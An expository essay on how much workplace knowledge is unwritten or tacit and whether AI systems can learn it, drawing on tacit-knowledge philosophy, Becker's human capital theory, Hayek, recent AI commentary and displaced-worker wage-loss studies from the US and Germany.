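# How Much of What Employers Want Is Unwritten, and Whether AI Can Infer It

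## What counts as unwritten firm and job-specific knowledge

Unwritten knowledge is knowledge that is relevant to a task but not recorded in any document. Every workplace depends on some of it. Economists study it, under other names, as one reason experienced staff can be worth more to their own employer than to anyone else, and philosophers study it as a puzzle about skill. It also matters in practice now that companies give office work to AI systems, which learned mostly from text.

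Suppose an advertising agency hires someone, and in her second week her manager asks her to prepare the March report for a client, a chain of furniture shops. The report sets out what the chain spent on advertising, what sales followed and what the agency proposes next. A colleague who has prepared this report every month for two years can do it in an afternoon.

Some of what the newcomer needs is in public text, such as how to work out the advertising cost of each sale. Some is in the agency's internal records, such as the February report, the contract that lists the measures the client pays for, and a support ticket about the sales tracker failing for two days in March. Together, these sources make up codified knowledge. A colleague could tell her other things in a minute if she knew to ask, such as that the client's finance director compares every month with the same month a year earlier,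 and that nobody has included the outlet shop since an argument about it two years ago. When her manager reads the draft, he or she feels that the second paragraph will alarm the client and rewrites it, but cannot quite explain what was wrong. That judgment relies on tacit knowledge in the narrow sense, which its holder cannot fully state even when asked. Many writers also use "tacit" for knowledge a colleague could state, such as the practice of leaving out the outlet shop, and this causes a good deal of confusion.

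Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* recounts how the economists Cowan, David and Foray objected in 2000 to colleagues who treated all uncodified knowledge as tacit. They distinguished between knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge they could articulate, and knowledge they cannot. They also noticed that a group may know its manual so well that nobody opens it any more, so an outside observer concludes that no manual exists. Some of what looks unwritten in an office is probably written down in an old onboarding guide.

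Rules like the one about the outlet shop go unwritten, according to the economists, when writing them down and keeping the document up to date would take more effort than it is worth. Where everyone already agrees on a rule, no dispute arises that would make someone write it down. In *Hivemind*, a design for sharing knowledge between employees' AI assistants, Sundaresan (2026) adds that people are busy, nothing prompts them, and they do not know who would benefit.

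### What a language model sees of one workplace

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first run an enormous body of text through it, much of it public, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the words that actually came next. Preference feedback comes later, when people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the standard method, developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Developers also train models on tasks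 that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. The text used in the first stage might include the agency's website, some of its job adverts and an article about an old campaign, but the preference feedback most likely includes nothing about the agency. The raters have never met the furniture chain, and their marks reflect what people tend to like in a report. The model receives the agency's own material only in use, when someone pastes in a document or connects it to the files. That normally leaves the model's numbers unchanged, so next month's session starts afresh unless the agency keeps notes for it or trains the model further.

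Public text is therefore the easy case, and AI can use internal records if it has access to them. Assistants already query company wikis, code repositories, project trackers and chat systems, as Sundaresan describes. These records can also hint at rules that nobody wrote down. If none of twenty old reports mentions the outlet shop, that is a strong hint to leave it out of the next one, though the reports do not give the reason or show when the rule would lapse.

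An AI can learn what colleagues could say but have not written down only by asking them or from a record of their conversations. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested asking in simulated companies, where the description of a database table was scattered among the employees and an AI agent had to rebuild it by talking to them one after another. The agent achieved a recall of 94.9%, often without ever reaching the employee who was the original source. That score is impressive, but the task was easier than a newcomer's because someone had already put the knowledge into words and the agent knew which table to ask about. The newcomer doesn't know that the outlet shop exists, so she wouldn't think to ask about it.

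Real colleagues may also decline to answer. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) found that workers hold back expertise once they learn that it can train AI. A later version of the experiment, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, had 971 participants. Of those who watched a video explaining that records of their behaviour could train AI, 41% refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey answers, compared with 25% of those whose video left this out. Survey answers are very different from knowledge of clients built up over a career, so the gap may not be the same size in an office.

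Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, came closer to real work by having 61 professionals complete simulated tasks from their own occupations. The participants then decided whether others could reuse the results. They were less willing to authorise reuse by AI systems than by human professionals. Those who did agree to AI reuse released their conversations, where one would expect the outlet shop to come up, less often than their finished output or written reasoning.

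### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot say how. Polanyi explains that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on its parts, and is aware of the parts only through what they contribute. If she turns her full attention to the separate movements, the performance fails. Recognising things works the same way. Medical students can read lists of symptoms, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside, under a teacher. The teacher can never put everything into words, so the student has to discover the rest by her own effort.

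Polanyi later summarized this as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that this could mean "cannot tell at this moment" or "cannot ever tell". The difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to get the knowledge into a machine.

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. In a 2011 reply to two reviewers of his book, published in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery*, he describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or does not realise that you need to be told. The outlet shop belongs here, so a good part of what Collins calls tacit is merely unwritten in the narrower vocabulary. Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle, for which Polanyi gave a formula: the radius of the corrective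 turn should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No rider can use that formula, though a fast enough robot might. Collective tacit knowledge depends on judgement that people acquire by living in a society or a group. The physician Stephen Henry, one of the reviewers, gives the example of a patient who found her doctor kinder than the last one. She can report that judgement, but there is no general formula for what counts as kind in a doctor. The manager's sense that a paragraph will alarm the client seems to be collective tacit knowledge too.

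Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that collective knowledge will resist this "as far as we can foresee". Sundaresan adopts the same division but places both somatic and collective knowledge beyond the reach of AI memory. This is an assumption in a design proposal that did not measure it, and it bears on the larger claim that AI cannot handle local knowledge. It also conflates stating a rule with learning from examples. Henry doubted in 2011 that anyone could build a machine to identify a rash that kept changing its shape and place. That example now looks dated, because image classifiers learn from labelled photographs without stated rules for what a rash looks like.

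Henry and his colleagues offer a small clue about how much of the total is relational. They filmed doctors with their patients and then asked both to comment on the recordings. Most of the comments concerned things that people had failed to notice at the time, which counts as relational knowledge. But people can only tell an interviewer what they can put into words, so this method could hardly have found much of any other kind.

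Collins's earlier fieldwork shows that useful details can also pass between people who don't know they matter. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No scientist managed it from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. One lead, for example, had to be short because of its electrical inductance, and some builders got it right by copying an existing design without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew about the lead, it is odd to call this knowledge. That seems fair as philosophy, but the short lead still spread between laboratories, and a model that imitates past reports may likewise reproduce useful features that no one at the agency noticed.

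### Doing it well and doing what was wanted

Knowledge can be sorted by what it is about, as well as by where it is held and whether anyone can put it into words. Know-how is knowing how to achieve a result. Knowledge of intent is knowing what result the principal (the person or organisation one acts for) wants, including standards, priorities and exceptions.

Two people at the agency illustrate the difference between job-specific knowledge and general skill. The first, who came from a rival firm, builds flawless charts but spends three pages of the March report on web searches, not knowing that the client will use it to decide whether to keep a television campaign. The second has sat in on every client meeting and knows that the television question belongs on page one, but cannot do the analysis to answer it. Telling them both exactly what the report is for would let the first produce a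 good report, but it would not help the second, who already knows.

Intent turns up in all four places where the newcomer had to look. The contract states some of it, ordinary professional norms are in public text, the finance director's preference is something a colleague could mention, and the manager who will know a good paragraph when she sees one has standards she cannot fully state. One of the simulated tasks that Song and colleagues used is a good specimen. A salesperson negotiates a renewal with a customer who wants a larger discount than she may approve, and granting it could set a precedent for other accounts. Skill at negotiating does not tell her which precedents her employer would mind. (The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's contrast between "knowing-that" and "knowing-how", which Song and colleagues cite, is a different one. It concerns whether a person who can do a thing can also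 state what doing it involves.)

### Who else would pay for it

Nobody can observe unwritten knowledge directly, so much of the evidence on its size comes from pay. The theory behind that evidence comes from the economist Gary Becker's chapter *Investment in Human Capital* (1994; first version 1962), which divides training by where it raises a worker's output. General training raises it equally at many firms. Specific training raises it more at the firm that provides it, and completely specific training raises it only there. Most training is a mixture. Becker counts familiarising new employees with the organisation as specific, since what they learn is worth less elsewhere. Later economists added a middle category, occupation-specific human capital, which is useful in one kind of job at many employers.

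It is tempting to treat "firm-specific" and "unwritten" as the same thing, but the client report has entries in every box:

| | Written down | Not written down |
|---|---|---|
| Useful almost anywhere | Percentages, spreadsheet formulas | Sensing that a reader has lost the thread |
| Useful at any advertising agency | How to calculate advertising cost per sale | Suspecting a broken tracker when sales suddenly jump |
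| Useful at this agency only | The contract, the February report | The outlet shop, the finance director's habit |

Becker's category of specific investment is even broader because it includes recruitment fees and time spent on interviews, which don't teach anyone how to do the job.

Who pays while the newcomer learns? If the training is general, she does. Rival agencies would bid for her new skill, so her employer cannot recover the cost later and offers a lower starting wage instead. Specific training is harder. If the agency bore the whole cost and afterwards paid her only what she could earn elsewhere, she would lose nothing by leaving, and the agency would lose its investment. If she bore the whole cost in return for higher pay later, a layoff would wipe out hers. Becker's solution is that they share. The agency pays her more after training than other firms would, which makes her less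 likely to quit, and she accepts part of the cost in lower pay at the start. For completely specific training the starting wage is

W = MP′ − (1 − a)C,

where MP′ is what she could have produced in that period without the training, C is the full cost of the training including lost output, and *a* is the fraction of the return that goes to the firm. Say she could have produced $5,000 in her first month, the training costs $2,000 and *a* is 0.6. Her wage is then $4,200. She has put in $800 and the agency $1,200, and each later collects in the same proportion.

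The theory does not fix *a*, which depends on, among other things, how readily workers quit when wages fall short and how readily firms lay people off when profits do. Its value matters for reading the evidence. If the newcomer loses her job after training, her pay can fall only by her own part of the return, because the agency's part never appeared in her wages. Becker quotes the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall on an extreme case, a head clerk whose knowledge of the business is useless anywhere else. Losing him might cost the firm several times his salary, yet he probably could not get half that salary from another employer.

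## Three views on how much is unwritten and whether AI can learn it

Marshall's head clerk knew things about the business that no other firm would have paid for. If an AI replaced him today, would it have to learn those things, and could it? Some writers think most of this knowledge is never recorded in text, so a model trained on text will miss it. Others think the firm's records and conversations contain nearly all of it, but companies have not handed these over yet. A more radical possibility is that the clerk's knowledge of how things get done will stop mattering once developers can train AI on results.

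### Knowledge held by the person on the spot

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the classic statement of the pessimistic view in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, while arguing about whether a central board could plan an economy. He granted that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said it would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples included a shipper who makes a living by using space on half-empty tramp steamers and an employee who knows that a machine is standing idle. To show how common such knowledge is, he reminded readers how much they had to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training, and how much of their working lives they spend "learning particular jobs".

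Hayek argues that people could not adequately report what they know to a central planning board. Circumstances change from day to day, and the board would receive them as statistics, which lump together things whose differences in location or quality may be decisive. The decision therefore has to stay with the "man on the spot", who learns from prices what he needs to know about everywhere else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without learning why.

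Hardly any of the local knowledge Hayek lists is tacit in the narrow sense, though people often cite him for the idea that such knowledge is tacit. The shipper could say in one sentence which steamer has room. But there are thousands of such facts, they soon go out of date, and the shipper profits from other people not knowing them. Hayek's complaint about statistics also applies poorly to a language model, which can read the shipper's emails as written.

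Inside a firm, people coordinate more through habit than through prices. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm stores its know-how mainly in routines, the regular ways its members get things done together, and retains that know-how by carrying them out. At the advertising agency, the March report may reach the client on time because each person knows what to do when it reaches them, though nobody could describe the whole process. An AI that interviewed everyone would learn each person's part but might still not see how the parts fit together. Nelson and Winter also described routines as a truce between people whose interests conflict. Leaving out the outlet shop looks like such a truce, and an AI that put the shop back could restart the argument even if all its figures were right.

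The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extend this line of thought to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026). They point out that developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes the models do worse in rare situations. They borrow a contrast that two computer scientists, Alkhatib and Bernstein, drew in 2019. An official who meets a marginal case uses it to refine her understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, possibly with misplaced confidence. The contrast best fits a fixed classifier. Farrell and Shalizi maintain that language models are not fundamentally different. However, a language model can at least ask a colleague about a case that looks odd, if the oddness shows up in what it has read.

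The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from software engineering, where AI writes a great deal of code and few regulations restrict it. They argue that engineers' scarce effort goes into deciding what to build and into checking the result and answering for it, and that typing code was never the bottleneck. Both tasks, they say, depend on a deep understanding "of the codebase, the business, and the environment". They base this on engineers' accounts of what resists automation, which are a sensible source, though people may overrate the part of their job that only they can do. The programmer Simon Willison, who summarised their essay on his weblog in June 2026, broadly agrees but reports that AI already helps him with deciding and checking, so the argument rests mostly on the need for deep understanding.

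Narayanan had made a related point a year earlier. He suspected that most people would deny that their own job could be automated by splitting it into well-defined tasks and automating each one. They find the idea plausible for other people's jobs because they cannot see the nuances. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the more general argument that AI brings benefits and risks when organisations deploy it, and that a long causal chain separates deployment from what a model can do in the laboratory. Unwritten knowledge would be one reason the chain is long, but their thesis does not depend on it.

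Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, sees a different obstacle, which is that models don't build on experience as people do. Patel interviews AI researchers on a podcast and estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors had become extremely good because they kept noticing small things about the audience and about what excites him. He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes to play from. Summaries of past sessions did not solve the problem. The coding tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement that he and it had worked out together, because the summary no longer included the reason for it.

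The five out of ten is out of date because Patel was using models from the first half of 2025. His passing remark about writing an essay with a model matters more. When he replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs. The model could learn much of his taste from a few examples, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. That failure to retain knowledge doesn't support the idea that AI can't acquire it. Patel expects a solution. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job on the job as easily as a person does, and noted that its copies could then pool what each had learned.

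### Handing over the records

Samuel Albanie, a machine learning researcher, made the more hopeful case in a comment on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by the evaluation group METR. The paper tracked the length of tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Albanie predicted that this length would soon grow faster than METR's trend.

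Albanie notes that METR fitted its trend to "low-context" tasks, where prior familiarity helps a person little. Most long paid tasks are "high-context". METR also tried a few of these, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Albanie uses ten as a rule of thumb. He attributes most of the gap to what the maintainers had already learned, but allows that the maintainers METR hired may also be unusually good at this work.

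Albanie says the AI agents lacked most of what a new member of staff would come across, such as chat threads, emails, plans, priorities, records of earlier work on the same server and transcripts of conversations. He calls this missing material the "context overhang". Companies had left it out because it sits in formats meant for people and because handing it over creates security risks, but he expected them to overcome both problems for the commercial rewards. A model also reads far faster than a person, so it could take in 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads before starting work, which no newcomer will ever do. He expected the gain to be sharp at first and to level off as the most useful records ran out.

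Part of this has already happened, since the assistants Sundaresan describes search company wikis and chat. The argument is weakest in the step from having the records to benefiting from them. Albanie thinks that agents given this material will gain at least most of what staff gain from onboarding, but his main support is that he sees "no compelling reason" why they should not. Patel's lost summaries may be one reason, and Nelson and Winter's routines another. Transcripts of conversations also differ from emails because they exist only if someone was recording. The tenfold gap doesn't measure unwritten knowledge either, since a maintainer may be quick largely because she has read the code, which is all written down.

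Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, engage directly with Hayek. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig was then at Harvard and OpenAI. They ask what follows if AI makes local knowledge "alienable", meaning that it can be separated from the person who has it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager can put effort into something no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties later divide the proceeds according to what each could have added to the others' efforts.

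Who should own the ovens? Take the value of a little more effort by one manager when she and headquarters work together with her café alone. Let α be the fraction of that value she could realise without headquarters, and let λ be the factor by which running both cafés together would multiply it. One part of her reward is the same whoever owns the ovens. The rest depends on ownership:

- If she owns her café, she gets 1/6 + α/2 of that value, because she can carry on alone if talks with headquarters break down.
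- If headquarters owns both cafés but her knowledge and the other manager's cannot move, she gets 1/6. Headquarters cannot use the second café in a deal with her alone, since it is worthless without the other manager's knowledge.
- If headquarters owns both cafés and the knowledge too, she gets λ/6.

So while knowledge can't be moved, she should own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once it can be moved, central ownership is sure to do better whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, this condition is met when running the cafés together raises the value of her effort by more than 60%.

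The algebra shows who should be in charge if knowledge can move. It assumes that AI makes knowledge movable, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give separate evidence for this. AI turns old archives into searchable data and learns experts' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking. Once, only a shopkeeper knew of a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but now Walmart's head office can find it in the sales data. As early as the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. These examples are real, but they are easy cases because every sale leaves a record of what the retailer wants to know, whereas sales data would not include the argument about the outlet shop.

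Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines do worse on rare cases and may always struggle to learn people's preferences perfectly, especially idiosyncratic ones. They answer that such doubts "push against the premise" of the volume they were writing for, which was about AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. That answer is fair in a thought experiment about such an AI, but it isn't evidence that AI will learn what a particular finance director likes.

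Farrell and Shalizi, though sceptical, think language models can go "a remarkable way" towards combining scattered information once machines can read it. They imagine paperwork in a Nebraska field office that becomes valuable when someone combines it with figures from Florida and national data from Washington. They worry about the details a model drops in the process, because no one can easily tell which ones it has dropped.

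In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb agrees that AI could make tacit knowledge transferable but disputes where that knowledge starts out. He points out that a franchise manual already covers many local decisions, while much of the tacit skill in marketing and supply sits at headquarters. AI might therefore transfer knowledge from headquarters to the restaurants and let the owner of one manage without the chain. His reply is mainly about who gains power, but it also implies that measuring unwritten knowledge by studying only front-line staff would miss what headquarters knows.

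### Training on the results

Companies that want to automate their work usually begin by finding out how they do it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, questions whether this is the right place to start in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, an essay he wrote soon after OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The garbage can is a theory of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers are mixed together, and decisions often depend on which of them happen to meet. Mollick also cites Ruthanne Huising's account of employees who mapped their company's processes and found that nobody used the outputs of some of them. Ordinary automation needs clear rules, and a company like that has few.

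The bitter lesson, from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that programs with human knowledge built in have repeatedly lost to more general methods with more computing power. Chess programmers, for example, built in centuries of advice about openings and king safety. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero started from little more than the rules, played against itself and surpassed all their programs. If offices are like chess, a firm can ignore its tangled procedures, because "what matters is knowing good output when you see it," as Mollick puts it. The firm can define a good sales report, let the AI find its own way to produce one, and train it on ratings of the results.

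Mollick gave two agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent, the same request for a chart comparing the best human and computer chess players over the years. Manus's makers had written hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to draw up a to-do list, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent on final results. Both produced a chart, but ChatGPT agent found more credible sources for one disputed rating, and its spreadsheet worked, while Manus's had errors. One request proves little. Because this one included almost everything a stranger would need to know, it tests whether training on results gives better know-how but barely tests knowledge of intent.

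Mollick raises this possibility without endorsing it. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, came closer to asserting it in an interview that Patel quotes. Bricken said it is "sufficiently easy to collect data" on white-collar tasks for AI to automate them within five years, even if progress in AI otherwise stopped. Patel replied that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Patel's editors improved without anyone building a special training exercise for every part of their work.

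The idea is attractive to anyone worried about tacit knowledge. The agency's manager could not explain what was wrong with the second paragraph, but she could still mark it down. Training on her marks might capture knowledge that interviews and records never would, because she would not have to put it into words.

Training on results is difficult here because someone has to grade the work. The rules of chess determine who won, but whether the March report is any good depends on the finance director and the outlet shop, so whoever grades it has to know about them. Training on results can remove the need to know how the agency produces its reports, but a person who knows what the client wants still has to supply that information. Feedback is also slow. AlphaZero could play millions of games, whereas the furniture chain gets twelve reports a year, and an unhappy client may not say which paragraph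 was the problem.

Sometimes even the people in charge haven't settled what a good result would be. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the Work Projects Administration, the American job-creation agency of the 1930s, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Optimisation needs a score, and there is no formula for how much of one goal is worth how much of the other. In a smaller example, an AI that saw only outputs would cancel a meeting that produces nothing useful, but such a meeting may still be what holds a team together, as a consultant to non-profit organisations argued in a comment under Mollick's essay.

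Mollick leaves open whether organisations will turn out to be "chess games that yield to computational scale" or too messy for an AI to get through without understanding them.

### What the disagreement turns on

If workers need little firm-specific knowledge, the dispute hardly matters. A skilled outsider would match an insider within a few weeks, and so might an AI with general skill and a decent briefing. Hayek thought people spend a lot of time learning particular jobs but gave no figure, and Albanie's factor of ten comes from five problems in one organisation's code. The pay that workers lose when their employer closes is a much broader measure, though it leaves out the firm's share of the return on this knowledge.

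It also matters whether the knowledge is specific to one firm or common to the occupation. If most of what the head clerk knew would have been useful at any similar firm, a developer could collect examples from a few firms and sell the trained model to all such firms, much as Bricken expects. If it was useful only at his own firm, each firm would have to supply its own examples, and an agency that produces twelve reports a year for a client has few examples to supply.

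Albanie's case also depends on how much of this knowledge somebody has written down, even if only in a chat message. If most of it is written down, the remaining problems are access and security, but better access will not help much if very little of it is.

Even complete records may leave the principal's wishes unclear. Suppose the AI has every draft that the agency's manager ever corrected, and she has several times cut a paragraph about falling sales. She may think bad news should never go into a report. Or she may want the client to hear it by telephone first, and nobody had yet called when she cut those paragraphs. The old drafts fit both explanations. Then sales collapse in April, and the account manager phones the client. The next report should leave out the collapse if the first explanation is right, but include it if the second is. The AI could find out by asking the manager, provided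 it notices the ambiguity and she can say what her reason was.

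## What displaced workers' pay losses show about firm-specific knowledge

If experienced workers' pay falls when their employer closes, and then stays low, part of their old pay must have depended on where they worked. Economists have measured this loss many times and found that it is large on average. They disagree about how much of it comes from lost knowledge, because people can lose several other things along with a job.

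### Why economists study mass layoffs

Pay changes after mass layoffs are a better guide to what firm-specific knowledge is worth than pay changes after most other job moves. People who quit usually have a better job to go to, so their pay may rise even if they leave a lot of useful knowledge behind. People who are dismissed individually may have been performing badly, and their pay might have stagnated anyway. When a firm lays off a third of its staff, the cause is more likely to be the firm's problems than the workers' performance.

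Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992, usually cited in its 1993 journal version) set the pattern for later studies. They linked earnings records for 5% of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986 with information about each firm. Among people who had been with the same firm since at least 1974, they followed 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed. They counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce in the following year was more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

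Six years after a mass layoff, people were still earning about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their former earnings. People who left healthier firms lost about half as much at first and recovered within three to five years. Jacobson and colleagues thought this group probably included more people who had quit or had few firm-specific skills to lose.

### Measuring the loss

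Researchers estimate what a laid-off worker would have earned if she had kept her job by looking at the pay of similar workers who kept theirs. Suppose she earned $6,000 a quarter before the layoff and $5,000 five years later, while the similar workers' pay rose from $6,000 to $6,500. Her estimated loss is $1,500 a quarter, which includes the $1,000 drop in her pay and the $500 raise she missed.

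Jacobson and colleagues made this comparison for every quarter at once with the equation

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is what worker *i* earned in quarter *t*. The constant αᵢ covers her lasting traits that affect earnings, γₜ covers changes in everyone's earnings that quarter, and xᵢₜ covers age and sex. Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if she lost her job exactly *k* quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for people who stayed. The main estimate, δₖ, is the average gap between actual and expected earnings *k* quarters after the layoff, and εᵢₜ is chance variation. The estimated loss was slightly larger in a second version that included a separate rate of pay growth for each worker, in case firms had laid off people whose pay was growing slowly anyway.

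The equation also covers the five years before the layoff, when *k* is negative. Earnings started to slip about three years before workers left, and by the final quarter they were around $1,000 below the expected level. Comparing pay after the layoff only with pay in the year before it would have shown a loss about half as big.

The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at their firm until the records ended. This probably exaggerates the loss, because some workers in any group would normally lose their jobs within a few years. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) instead paired each displaced worker with someone in the same broad industry who had a similar wage, age, education, tenure and employer size, and kept that person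 in the comparison whatever happened to them afterwards, including a layoff.

The Pennsylvania records also gave the industry of each new job. Six years after losing a manufacturing job, workers who had left manufacturing were earning 38% less than expected. Those who had moved to a different manufacturing industry were earning 18% less, and those who had found work in the same narrow industry were earning 20% less. Workers in this last group could still use what they knew about their industry's products and methods, so losing the use of that knowledge cannot explain the whole loss.

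Jacobson and colleagues concluded that displaced workers had lost "some unidentified attribute of the employment relationship". They considered firm-specific skill, but the pay data didn't fit that explanation well. Newcomers learn fastest at the beginning, so displaced workers' pay should have grown faster in their new jobs than it would have in their old ones. It did not, and it recovered little after the third year. The researchers called their conclusions tentative and left the cause open.

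### Splitting pay into worker, employer and match

To identify the missing attribute, economists had to separate the pay that follows a worker from job to job from the pay that depends on her employer. In 1999 Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis proposed what is now the standard method, which treats the logarithm of a person's wage as the sum of a worker effect, an employer effect, some controls such as the year, and a remainder. The worker effect is the general level of pay she takes with her. The employer effect, or employer pay premium, goes to everyone at the firm.

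Researchers can estimate a firm's pay premium only from workers who change employers. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically gain 10%, and those who move from B to A typically lose about 10%, B's premium is roughly 10% higher than A's.

A match effect is the lasting part of pay specific to one worker at one employer. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, calculated match effects for workers in Washington State. They first removed the average effects of calendar year and time in the job from each wage. They then averaged the remainder over a worker's whole time with an employer, and subtracted the worker effect and the employer's premium.

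Suppose a designer could earn $30 an hour at a firm that pays no premium. Her present firm pays everyone 10% extra, which brings her to $33, and pays her alone another 10%, called a match effect, which brings her to $36.30. The firm closes, and she finds a job at $31.50 at a firm that pays everyone a 5% premium, with no match effect for her. Her wage has fallen by 13%. On the logarithmic scale, where the parts add up exactly, about a third of the fall comes from the lower premium and two thirds from the lost match effect.

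Real losses also have a third part, which Lachowska and colleagues call the direct effect of displacement. It is whatever the first two parts do not explain, including the loss of pay increases that came with time in the old job and any stigma that makes new employers wary of laid-off workers.

Employers in Washington State report each worker's hours as well as earnings, so researchers can separate the effect of fewer hours from that of lower hourly wages. Lachowska and colleagues compared 2,690 people who lost their jobs around a mass layoff in 2008–2010, after at least six years with one employer, with 13,290 people who kept the same employer through 2014. In the quarter after the layoff, the displaced workers earned 49% less than expected, mostly because they worked fewer hours. Five years later they earned about 16% less, and lower hourly wages accounted for about 70% of that loss. Both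 groups were limited to people who had claimed unemployment benefit at some point, so the comparison group had been through at least one temporary layoff. Without that restriction, the five-year loss was 23%.

Firm-specific knowledge should affect the value of an hour's work, so the fall in hourly wages is the more relevant loss. These wages fell by 11.5 log points, or about 11%. Lost employer premiums explained 17% of that fall and lost match effects 57%, leaving 26% for the direct effect.

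The premium's share is so small because most of these workers did not move to employers with lower premiums. When Lachowska and colleagues sorted employers into five groups by premium, 70% of displaced workers had stayed in the same group or moved to a higher one, but they still took a pay cut. A worker whose new employer had the same premium could expect to earn about 16% less per hour two years after the layoff.

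### Why Germany looks so different

In Washington, most of the lasting wage loss came from something particular to the worker and her employer, and knowledge is a plausible explanation, but German researchers find nearly the opposite.

Schmieder and colleagues followed West German men who had at least three years' tenure and lost their jobs at workplaces with 50 or more staff. The men's daily wages fell by 8% to 9% at first, and the loss shrank very gradually to about 6%. The employer premium they received fell by about 6 points and hardly recovered in 15 years, so the lost premium was about as large as the whole long-run wage loss. When Schmieder and colleagues made a shorter comparison with Washington, the lost premium accounted for roughly 75% of the wage loss.

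They also sorted the men by their former employer's pay premium. Those from the lowest fifth lost no premium on average, and their wages did not fall permanently. This counts against firm-specific knowledge as the explanation for the lasting loss, because these men had also spent years learning how one workplace operated. Either that knowledge had added little to their pay, or they soon learned something equally valuable in their next job.

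Fackler, Mueller and Stegmaier reach a similar result in *Explaining Wage Losses After Job Displacement*, which covers displacements from both small and large German employers. They attribute wage losses "to a large extent" to lost premiums, whereas their 2017 draft attributed the losses fully to lost premiums. Losses were much greater for people who had worked for large employers, so studies that leave out small employers would tend to find a higher average loss.

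Ohio's results are similar to Washington's. Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025), in *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, found that displaced workers there had long-run earnings 22% below what they would otherwise have been, and attributed a quarter of that loss to lost employer pay premiums. The share ranged from 16% to 24% across the samples and definitions in their 2019 working paper. But it was about half for people laid off from manufacturing, so the share depends heavily on the kind of job lost, even within one state.

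Part of the gap between the countries arises because more of the displaced workers in Washington had worked for employers with low premiums, and so had little premium to lose. Schmieder and colleagues recalculated the German figure as if German workers had moved between high- and low-premium employers in the same proportions as workers in Washington. The premium's share fell from about 75% to 50%. When they applied the German proportions to Washington, the share there rose from about 15% to a little over 30%. Most of the gap remains in both cases. Washington workers who moved up to better-paying employers gained less than the new premium would predict, or even took a pay cut, whereas Germans who moved up generally gained. Schmieder and colleagues suggest that the depth of the 2008 recession may be part of the reason.

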